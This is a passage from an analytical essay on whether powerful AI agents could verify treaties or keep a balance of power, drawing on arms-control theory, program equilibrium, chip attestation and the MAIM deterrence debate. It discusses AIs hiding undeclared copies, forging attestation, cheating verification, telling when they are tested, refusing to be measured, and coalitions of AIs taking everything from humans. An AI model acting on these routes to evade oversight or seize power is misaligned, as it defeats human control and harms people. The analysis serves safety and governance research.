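### When inspection helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman's explanation for the rarity of arms control is that inspections reveal too much. In their model, one state could arm and another monitors it. In each period, the first state can spend *k* on a secret weapons program that succeeds with probability *λ*. If the program hasn't succeeded yet, the monitoring state detects it with probability *τ*. Leaving out discounting within a single period, the first state will keep to a deal if

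[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] · *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *S* is the largest reward the deal can offer it for complying, and *G* is how much better off it would be armed than caught. The right-hand side is the value of a period of cheating. The left-hand side is the reward times the chance of losing it, since the deal ends if the program succeeds or the other side detects it.

Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 60, *k* is 1 and *λ* is 10%. Cheating is then worth 5, and a 17% chance of detection per period is enough to prevent it. A more capable agent needs closer monitoring. If the cheater is twice as likely to succeed, cheating is worth 11 and the chance of detection per period has to rise to 44%.

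But inspectors who look for banned weapons also see where the guards stand and which doors are weak. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off, and it can make a deal impossible. In a simplified example, suppose two sides are evenly matched and war would destroy 20% of what they dispute. The inspected side can always expel the inspectors and fight on even terms, which is worth 40% of the prize to it. If the inspectors have learned enough to give their own side a 70% chance of winning, an attack is worth 56% to that side. The two claims total 96%, so some division can still satisfy both. If that chance rises to 80%, an attack is worth 64%, the claims total 104%, and no division can satisfy both.

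The historical evidence for this trade-off is fairly good. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore reassured nobody, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of the period limited the building of large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

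The trade-off could be worse for AI systems than for states. Unlike someone who inspects a warship, an inspector who has read all of an AI's code could end up with a copy of it, and could then search that copy for flaws at leisure.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would be possible however quickly a cheater could arm. With perfect monitoring, the victim would see the violation at once and respond just as fast as it would have without a treaty, so the treaty would leave it no worse off. A rival that can arm quickly is dangerous without a treaty too. This reasoning applies to a promise not to build something new. An agent that had scrapped existing defenses to comply would be worse off after a violation than if it had never signed, so it would still have to worry about how quickly a cheater could arm.

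### Programs that read each other

Programs might be able to open up their decision-making in a way that governments can't. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that will act on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe Tennenholtz's example, CliqueBot, which in the case of arms would look like this:

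```
if other_program == this_program:
    hold back
else:
    arm
```

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each side got 3 if both held back, 2 if both armed, 4 for arming alone and 1 for holding back alone. Two CliqueBots hold back and get 3 each. If one player submits any other program, its CliqueBot opponent will arm, so the player gets at most 2. Neither player can gain by switching, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium, which it is not in the ordinary game. CliqueBot also arms in the same move as a cheater, so the cheater gets no head start.

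CliqueBot is fragile, however. One extra space in the other program's code is enough to make it arm, so two peaceful AI systems from different developers would never recognize each other. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed programs that look for mathematical proofs about each other's behavior. Andrew Critch's later version, DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), holds back if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will hold back against it. Otherwise it arms. No other program can exploit it, because a valid proof can't be wrong about what the other program will do.

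Two DupocBots also hold back when they meet, if they can search for long enough proofs. This is much less obvious, since each seems to be waiting for proof that the other has found a proof. It follows from Löb's theorem, which states that a system able to prove "if *X* is provable, then *X* is true" can also prove *X*. Let *X* be the statement that DupocBot holds back against its copy. If there were a short enough proof of *X*, DupocBot would find it and hold back, so *X* would be true. A proof system can establish this about DupocBot, so it can also prove *X*.

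Small changes in such programs can have unexpected effects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, found designs that seem bound to fight each other but cooperate, and others that do the reverse. They also listed ten open problems. Duclaux and colleagues did not settle until 2026 what happens when DupocBot meets a program that cooperates unless it finds proof of defection. An agent with something at stake in such a meeting would want to know the outcome beforehand.

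Another approach is to run the other program and see what it does. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and they never finish. Caspar Oesterheld's solution, published in 2019, is a program that holds back without simulating its opponent in a small share of cases, say 5%. In the other 95%, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually ends, after 20 levels on average, with a program holding back. Each level copies that result, so both programs always hold back. A program that always arms gets a payoff of 4 in 5% of games and 2 in the rest, or 2.1 on average, which is less than the 3 it would get by holding back.

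*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that simulating programs can cooperate with proof-seeking programs, so agents would not all have to use the same method. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) examines simulating programs in more depth.

Language models can already write programs for games of this type. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that models wrote both cooperative and deceptive programs.

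Real agents would rarely see all of each other's code, so Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only a probability for each program the opponent might be. Their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma used simple programs, not language models. In these experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also made cooperation more common when successful programs spread at the expense of others.

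How much transparency agents need depends on how much a cheater could gain. Suppose a cheating program has a probability *m* of passing for an honest one. With the numbers above, cheating brings 2 + 2*m* on average, which is less than 3 as long as *m* is below 50%, so fairly poor inspection would be enough. But if exploiting a trusting opponent were worth 100 instead of 4, because it meant permanent control, *m* would have to be below about 1%.

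### Can an agent tie its own hands?

Bostrom described another option for an agent that can rewrite itself. It could make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. Its motive could be entirely selfish, since others won't make deals with an agent they can't trust. This would directly address the commitment problem that a shift in power creates. A growing AI that valued, for its own sake, keeping its promise not to exploit its later strength would give weaker neighbors no reason to attack early.

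A bounded goal makes it easier to set a large enough penalty for breaking such a promise. If the red car is worth 1 to the agent, protecting it can't be worth more than 1, so an internal penalty of 2 for breaking the treaty is always enough. If an agent wants as many paperclips as possible, a big enough opportunity could outweigh any fixed penalty.

The treaty would still be difficult to word. An agent that cared only about not attacking anyone *itself* might build another machine to attack for it. An agent that kept the treaty no matter what would be vulnerable to one that didn't, so the treaty would have to release it if the other side cheated. It would then again need a way to detect cheating.

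Two agents could also replace themselves with a single successor, which they would design together to pursue a weighted mix of their goals:

*U* = *w* · *u*₁ + (1 − *w*) · *u*₂

This works well for the red car and the blue bicycle, because the successor can protect both. It works less well if the two agents want the same car in different colors. The successor would paint the car whichever color had the greater weight, so the agents might prefer to draw lots or take turns.

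A joint successor makes verification easier because neither agent has to understand the other's old code. Both can watch the new system being built and check every part of it. They could then hand over their resources in small steps, so that neither would gain much by backing out. One of them might still keep a secret reserve. If that reserve were 5% of its resources, the successor would be far stronger, so the reserve would be a serious threat only if an attack took very few resources.

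Agents that disagree about who would win a war could avoid the destruction by simulating the war and accepting the result as binding. Whether the loser would accept the result depends on why the outcome was uncertain. Suppose two agents each give themselves even odds, and a real war would destroy 20% of the prize. If the simulation uses both sides' secrets and shows that one agent would lose 95% of the time, that agent now expects only 4% of the prize from a real war, so it should settle for little more than that. But if the odds really are even, the simulation is no better than Powell's lottery, and the loser might fight anyway.

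The simulation would also need honest inputs, but agents would have the same reasons as in ordinary bargaining to exaggerate their strength or hide their plans.

### Is the code on display the code that is running?

All of these schemes assume that an agent really runs the code it shows and has no hidden copy running something else. Critch and colleagues assume that each side fully sees the other's true operating procedures. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption. An agent could show its rival a peaceful program in one building and run a hostile one in another. The rival could then correctly prove that the displayed program will hold back, and still be attacked by the hidden one.

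Computer chips can help with the first part of the problem through a procedure called attestation. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip and publishes a matching public key. When software loads, the chip calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The chip signs the hash with its secret key. A rival that has inspected the code can check the signature and compare the signed hash with the hash of the code it inspected.

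Cryptography may also ease the trade-off between transparency and security. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the data used. In principle, an AI could prove that it had stayed within a limit on computing power without revealing its code. Producing such a proof usually takes far more computing than the calculation itself, which is a serious drawback for large AI systems.

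*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, identifies six largely independent ways for states to verify each other's compliance, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and whistleblower programs. It concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies still need to be built or thoroughly tested.

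Existing chip security is also vulnerable to an owner with physical access to the chip, which matters a great deal between rivals. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the keys used for attestation, which an owner could use to forge evidence that a machine was running approved software. Inspectors would therefore also need seals, cameras or guards around the chips, which again creates the risk that inspection reveals too much.

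The mathematics behind verification could also fail. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses that had always existed in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

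The companies named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether any method that a treaty might rely on is affected. But the episode is a warning for agents that plan to trust each other's signatures, because the agent that is best at mathematics may be the first to find a flaw in the method they all use. It could then forge evidence for as long as it kept the flaw secret. A treaty could reduce this risk by requiring several kinds of proof based on different mathematics, although an agent able to break one might be able to break others. Replacing a broken signature method could also be slow if it is built into a chip's hardware.

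None of this reveals a copy that the agent never declared. An AI with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive, so a ban on spare copies would be close to impossible to enforce. But a copy can't do anything until somebody runs it on enough hardware, so inspectors would do better to look for the hardware.

Inspectors are more likely to catch a cheater who needs many hidden computers. If they visit 3% of all possible sites at random, they have only a 3% chance of finding a single hidden computer, but a 95% chance of finding at least one if the cheater needs computers at 100 different sites. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few secret weapons matter much less when the other side also has 100. Similarly, agents that kept moderate defenses would have less to fear from a hidden copy than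 agents that had disarmed completely.

### A cap on capability

A treaty could avoid the need to search for hardware by limiting how capable an AI may become. Perplexity might serve as the measure of capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that AI companies should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Companies would agree on common limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

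Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of what comes next are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is called the pretraining loss, after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

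*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's own figures in reply. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength, but identified three drawbacks of using it as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported the drawbacks in detail in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Pretraining loss doesn't measure anything a model learns later through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's measure of general capability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on how low loss could go would have blocked the weaker model first.

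Companies could also raise their loss on purpose. Kaplan thinks that changes to the training method could do this at almost no cost and without weakening the model. A cap on the first stage of training would also push companies to do more in the second, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI systems that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments in the second stage contributed to some recent incidents.

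Kaplan would therefore also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. An agent would find it harder to cheat on several measures at once. Tests of finished models have their own weakness, though, because a model may be able to tell that it is being tested. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays another problem with a pause. Companies could use it to find better training methods, and progress might be very fast once the pause ended or somebody broke it.

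Such a limit could quickly lose its safety margin if AI progress sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A company that was 0.1 away from a dangerous level would have needed four and a half years to reach it at the earlier rate, but would need less than eight months at the later one. Inspectors who relied on the old trend would therefore badly overestimate the breakout time.

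Comparing companies is also hard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing the numbers but notes that they depend on the training data and on how each company splits text into tokens. A fair comparison would require every company to use the same test texts. OpenAI's figures come from a sample of its own code. Rivals with that code could test their own models on it, but they could also train on it, which would ruin the test, and they would learn how OpenAI builds its systems. A neutral tester could keep the texts secret, but the companies would have to trust it with access to their models.

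Pachocki acknowledged that even publishing the scores shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but judged shared safety measures urgent enough to justify it. A company can make that judgment because it expects to survive if competitors learn how far along it is. An AI that expected a stronger rival to attack as soon as it looked weak might reasonably refuse to be measured.

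## Would a balance of power among AIs hold?

An AI that refuses to be measured or inspected might still leave its neighbors alone if it expected them to unite against any attacker. Scholars of international relations call this arrangement a balance of power. Unlike a treaty, it doesn't require trust or proof of anyone's motives, so in principle it restrains greedy agents as well as security seekers.

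### Allies and retaliation

Suppose four AIs have equal arms and one attacks another. The two bystanders don't care whether the victim achieves its goal, but they may fear being next. They can help at once, when the attacker faces three times its own strength, or wait and fight later, when the attacker may have captured the victim's arms.

We can use the contest success function to calculate which is safer. As before, a higher *m* means that a lead in arms raises the chance of winning by more. The figures are based on the assumption that the victim would attack nobody if it won.

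| Decisiveness *m* | Attacker defeats everyone if the bystanders help at once | Attacker defeats everyone if they wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 25% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 10% | 25% |

Joining in makes the bystanders safer only if *m* is above 1, and each would still prefer the other to do the fighting. So allies don't appear automatically, even when everyone can see the danger.

Retaliation can deter an attacker without any allies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a condition for two nuclear rivals. Let *π* be the chance that a first strike destroys the other side's ability to hit back, *D* the damage from retaliation, and *I* the cost of the attack. Striking first pays only if the gain *V* satisfies

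*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, a strike that is 90% likely to disarm the rival is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds about 12. At 50% the gain must exceed 102, and at 10% it must exceed 910. The paper argues that the threat of retaliation provides no such safeguard in a race to build AI of human level or beyond, because the loser would be too weak to carry it out.

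An AI with a single modest goal would have trouble making its threats believable. If its only goal concerns a car, for example, retaliating after a rival has destroyed the car achieves nothing. The AI could solve this by binding itself in advance to retaliate, but it would then also retaliate after a false alarm.

Credible threats don't always prevent escalation, either. In one of Payne's simulated crises, two copies of Claude that both made highly credible threats reached nuclear use on the fourth turn, and the game ended by the seventh. The two copies of GPT-5.2 in the 40-turn game described earlier made equally credible threats.

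### Would AI agents meet the conditions?

A balance of power is stable only if forces can survive a first strike, power shifts slowly and visibly enough for others to respond, there are several independent actors, and they can tell who attacked.

Copying itself can help an AI survive. In *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI hiding a copy of itself in a solar-powered trailer in a desert. But a copy in a trailer can't deter anyone unless it can reach weapons or a rival's computers. The rival must also know that the hidden force exists without learning where it is.

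AI might also expose forces that are now safe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns of a "transparent ocean" in which AI reveals the positions of nuclear submarines. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also say that fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire, even if the fear were unjustified.

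Rapid improvement is a bigger problem. Suppose one AI is always 30 days ahead of its rivals. If everyone's power doubles once a year, the leader is 6% stronger than each of them. If power doubles every 30 days, the leader is twice as strong, and four rivals together could still outmatch it. If power doubles every week, the leader is about 20 times as strong, and the four rivals would have little chance.

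Others may not notice such a shift in time. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states give each other "balance of power guarantees", assurances that AI development won't significantly change their relative strength. These would need the kind of verification discussed in the last section.

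Counting AIs can also overstate the number of independent actors in a balance of power. A thousand copies with one shared goal count as a single actor, since they could all switch sides together. Even AIs with different goals may share a flaw if they run on the same model, so one attack could remove several members of a coalition at once.

Attribution matters because deterrence depends on how much worse an AI can expect to fare if it attacks than if it doesn't. Suppose a victim would strike back at an AI 70% of the time if it were guilty and 20% of the time if it were innocent. Attacking then raises the AI's risk of punishment by only 50 percentage points. A third AI could also exploit misattribution by staging an attack that sets two rivals against each other.

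### Two powers, many, or one?

Polarity is the number of great powers in a system. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, theorists of polarity consider this number the most important influence on stability. Alliances form and shift when there are several great powers, while everyone else has to choose a side when there are two. A single dominant power is historically the rarest case.

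Waltz thought two powers were safest, because each has only one serious rival to watch and doesn't depend on unreliable allies. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued in 1964 that many powers were safer, since a state with many possible enemies can give each less attention and is less likely to get locked into a feud with one of them. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that one dominant power could keep the peace because no other state would be strong enough to challenge it.

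Some of the disagreement is about whether having more agents makes a balance more or less stable. Ten agents have 45 relationships that can go wrong, compared with one for two agents, but an aggressor among the ten also faces nine possible opponents. There are too few historical cases to settle the question, and the clearest example of two superpowers, the Cold War, was also a nuclear standoff, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of having only two powers. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) finds little evidence that a world of several unequal powers is worse for American interests than the alternatives.

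### Would a first AI allow a second?

A balance among AIs can form only if the first powerful one doesn't eliminate the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein (2023), in *The Polarity Problem*, model this as a race between an AI that tries to attack and a later one that tries to defend itself. The first AI ends up alone if

attack time < lag time + defense time

Suppose a second AI starts to develop 51 days after the first. If the first AI's attack takes 100 days and the second's defense takes 50, the defense is ready after 101 days, one day too late. If a shortage of resources makes both take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days but the defense is ready after 126 (51 + 75), so both AIs survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest limiting AIs' access to resources.

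Adding rivals makes it harder for one AI to win outright, because it has to beat all of them. If an attacker had an independent 92% chance of beating each of five rivals, it would have a 66% chance of beating them all. It would also have to divide its resources among the attacks. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has a further reason to defend itself, since a rival may strike first.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also recommend giving AIs bounded utility functions, so that eliminating rivals brings little extra benefit. As with other bids for dominance, this restrains an AI only if it already feels safe. An AI whose only goal was to keep a car, and whose car had a 60% chance of surviving alongside rivals, would still try to eliminate them if doing so had a 61% chance of making the car perfectly secure.

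The model is better at showing how a balance of power might begin than whether it would last. It covers only one round and assumes that a completed defense always works and that agents neither negotiate nor help their neighbors. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also rely on the view that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, but later evidence hasn't settled whether they do.

### Deterrence by sabotage

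The closest thing to a detailed plan for balancing AI power concerns states rather than AI agents. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into complete dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The measures escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centers and wider hostilities.

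Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a dangerous AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that MAIM therefore needs neither a second strike nor attribution. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to start a dangerous project, even if it would never learn who carried it out.

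But sabotage can maintain a balance of power only if it works, and David Abecassis (2025), in *Refining MAIM*, doubts that it could do more than delay a project. Developers can restart from a saved version of their model, and the Stuxnet attack on Iran probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In war games Abecassis has seen, both sides kept making progress despite repeatedly sabotaging each other.

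Sabotage might have to be very reliable to deter a state from racing. If a state values winning the race at 100 and losing a project to sabotage at −5, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage succeeds more than 95% of the time. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues make the related objection that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop voluntarily, since it loses its program whether it stops or is sabotaged.

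Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because the state has to divert resources from research to protection. If it ignores repeated warnings, it also reveals its intentions, and others can prepare stronger measures. This is a good argument for using the threat to slow a rival down, but they concede that some rivals may not be deterred.

Knowing when to act may be harder still. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AIs design their successors without human help. Abecassis objects that AI takes over research gradually, so it may be unclear when a state has crossed the line, and that the final steps could happen too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals would have months or years to respond under most projections, and that a threat can deter even if its trigger is vague.

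In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) warns that spies who count chips and data centers could miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that took far fewer resources to develop than its American rivals. False alarms are also dangerous. Suppose 2% of large projects are real bids for dominance, and spies correctly flag 90% of those but also flag 5% of harmless projects. About 27% of the flagged projects would then be real threats, so most sabotage based on these flags would hit harmless projects.

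Hendrycks and Khoja attribute these dangers to the race itself and say that MAIM's inspections and agreed warnings would reduce them. That may be true compared with an unregulated race, but Abecassis notes that the reasoning is circular. States are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, yet they need inspections to know when sabotage is justified. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also expect any such regime to be temporary because better hardware and algorithms will make dangerous projects easier to build.

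MAIM would be a poor fit for AIs that accumulate resources defensively. Under MAIM, each side is supposed to avoid shielding its AI projects too heavily, because a project that nobody can sabotage looks like a bid for dominance. An AI that wants to protect its car would want that kind of shield, but to keep the peace it would have to leave its computers open to attack by rivals it doesn't trust.

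### Would AIs keep the law for one another's sake?

Shared laws could make such threats less necessary. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that people already live peacefully with strangers through trade, contracts and law, without sharing their values. He recommends using the same institutions to keep peace among AIs and between AIs and people, and mixing the two groups so that many alliances include both. AIs that relied on those institutions for protection from one another would have a reason to preserve them.

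Guive Assadi points out in *The case for AI property rights* that the other 49 American states could overpower Alaska and take its roughly $1 trillion of wealth. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterward. AIs that robbed humans would likewise have to wonder which of them would be robbed next.

Suppose humans own 5% of all wealth and the AIs could seize that share and divide it in proportion to what they already have. Each would become about 5% richer. If the precedent raised an AI's own risk of losing everything by more than 5 percentage points, that AI would lose on average. An AI that only wants a red car has no use for the extra wealth, so the precedent alone could deter it, unless it also saw humans as a threat.

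Assadi lists three cases in which the argument fails. A single dominant AI would have nobody to fear. AIs that coordinated almost perfectly would not need property law to keep the peace. AIs might also agree that only AIs have rights. Assadi considers the first case unlikely, putting the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5% to 10%. Cotra and Denain later found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling much faster since early 2026, which suggests that Assadi's estimate, made no later than January 2026, may be too low.

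Yudkowsky and Soares think the third case is the likely one. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, they observe that nobody sees a farmer take a hen's eggs and concludes that the farmer would rob people. AIs could, without inconsistency, respect one another's property while taking ours. They might also be able to inspect each other's minds or jointly build a successor they both trust, while humans could not tell an honest design from a trap.

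Assadi replies that neural networks are hard to understand even for the AIs that run on them, and that one party could hide a flaw in a jointly built successor. Assadi also points out that Amazon coordinates far better than a person selling ice cream on a beach, yet the seller's property is safe. But the seller and Amazon's managers live under a government that neither controls, which weakens the comparison. Assadi's own worst case is Tasmania, where a much more powerful society arrived suddenly and destroyed one that shared no institutions with it. So the protection seems to depend on AIs joining human institutions gradually, before they are strong enough to replace those institutions.

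### One enforcer

A single enforcer could end the security dilemma by protecting everyone from everyone else. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" for a single decision-maker that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A world government or a single AI could be one.

Bostrom argues that a good singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent agencies may be unable to solve. If a singleton reliably protected both the car and the bicycle, neither AI would need arms. But a singleton can also be bad. An enforcer able to stop every attack could also take whatever it wanted, and nobody could correct a mistake in its goals once it was in place.

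Moving from a balance of power to a single enforcer may also be more dangerous than the balance itself. Each AI would want to become the enforcer or ensure that the enforcer shared its goals, and an AI that expected to fail at both would have reason to attack early. Jointly designing a successor to act as the enforcer could avoid this fight, but the successor would protect only the interests of those who helped design it.

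### Partners or outsiders?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans would probably be safer among many AIs than under one. If each AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, the chance that at least one does is 10% with a single AI and 88% with 20. This assumes that the chances are independent. If all developers made the same mistake in training, 20 AIs could be as unfriendly as one. A few friendly AIs might also be too weak to protect anybody, and a long war among AIs could kill human bystanders.

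Even unfriendly AIs might value human help, as great powers value small allies. Whether they would need it depends on how power is divided. Suppose a coalition prevails if it holds more than half of all power, and humans hold 4%:

| Power held by the AIs | Could humans tip the balance? |
|---|---|
| Two AIs with 48% each | Yes, any two of the three parties have a majority |
| One with 52%, another with 44% | No, the stronger AI has a majority alone |
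| Three with 32% each | No, any two AIs have a majority |
| Four with 24% each | Yes, if the AIs split two against two |

In the first case, humans have as much influence as either AI, despite holding a twelfth of its power. But they lose all that influence if one AI gains a few percentage points of power, or if the two AIs settle their differences. Saklakov notes that a human strategy of playing AIs against each other is hard to model, and conjectures that even one AI with an incentive to seize power could destabilize the system. A working balance might remove that incentive by making a seizure likely to fail, but humans would depend on the other AIs to maintain it.

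Yudkowsky and Soares object that AIs that had already agreed to divide the resources within reach would not want to divide them again with newcomers. A stable coalition of AIs could therefore keep the peace among themselves and still take everything from us. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that bargaining requires a balance of power that humans would lack. It compares AIs to an invasive species because developers build them to do the work humans do now.

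The objection is strongest for AIs that always want more. AIs with bounded goals could easily leave humans a share, but they might still exclude us because they fear we would build another superintelligence and upset the balance.

The case for expecting partnership is stronger in the early years, when AIs still need human workers, power plants and courts. Salib and Goldstein hope that trade will give humans and AIs a reason to keep the peace then. A balance that included humans from the start would be easier to keep than one they had to join later, but it would still offer them little protection once none of its AIs needed them.
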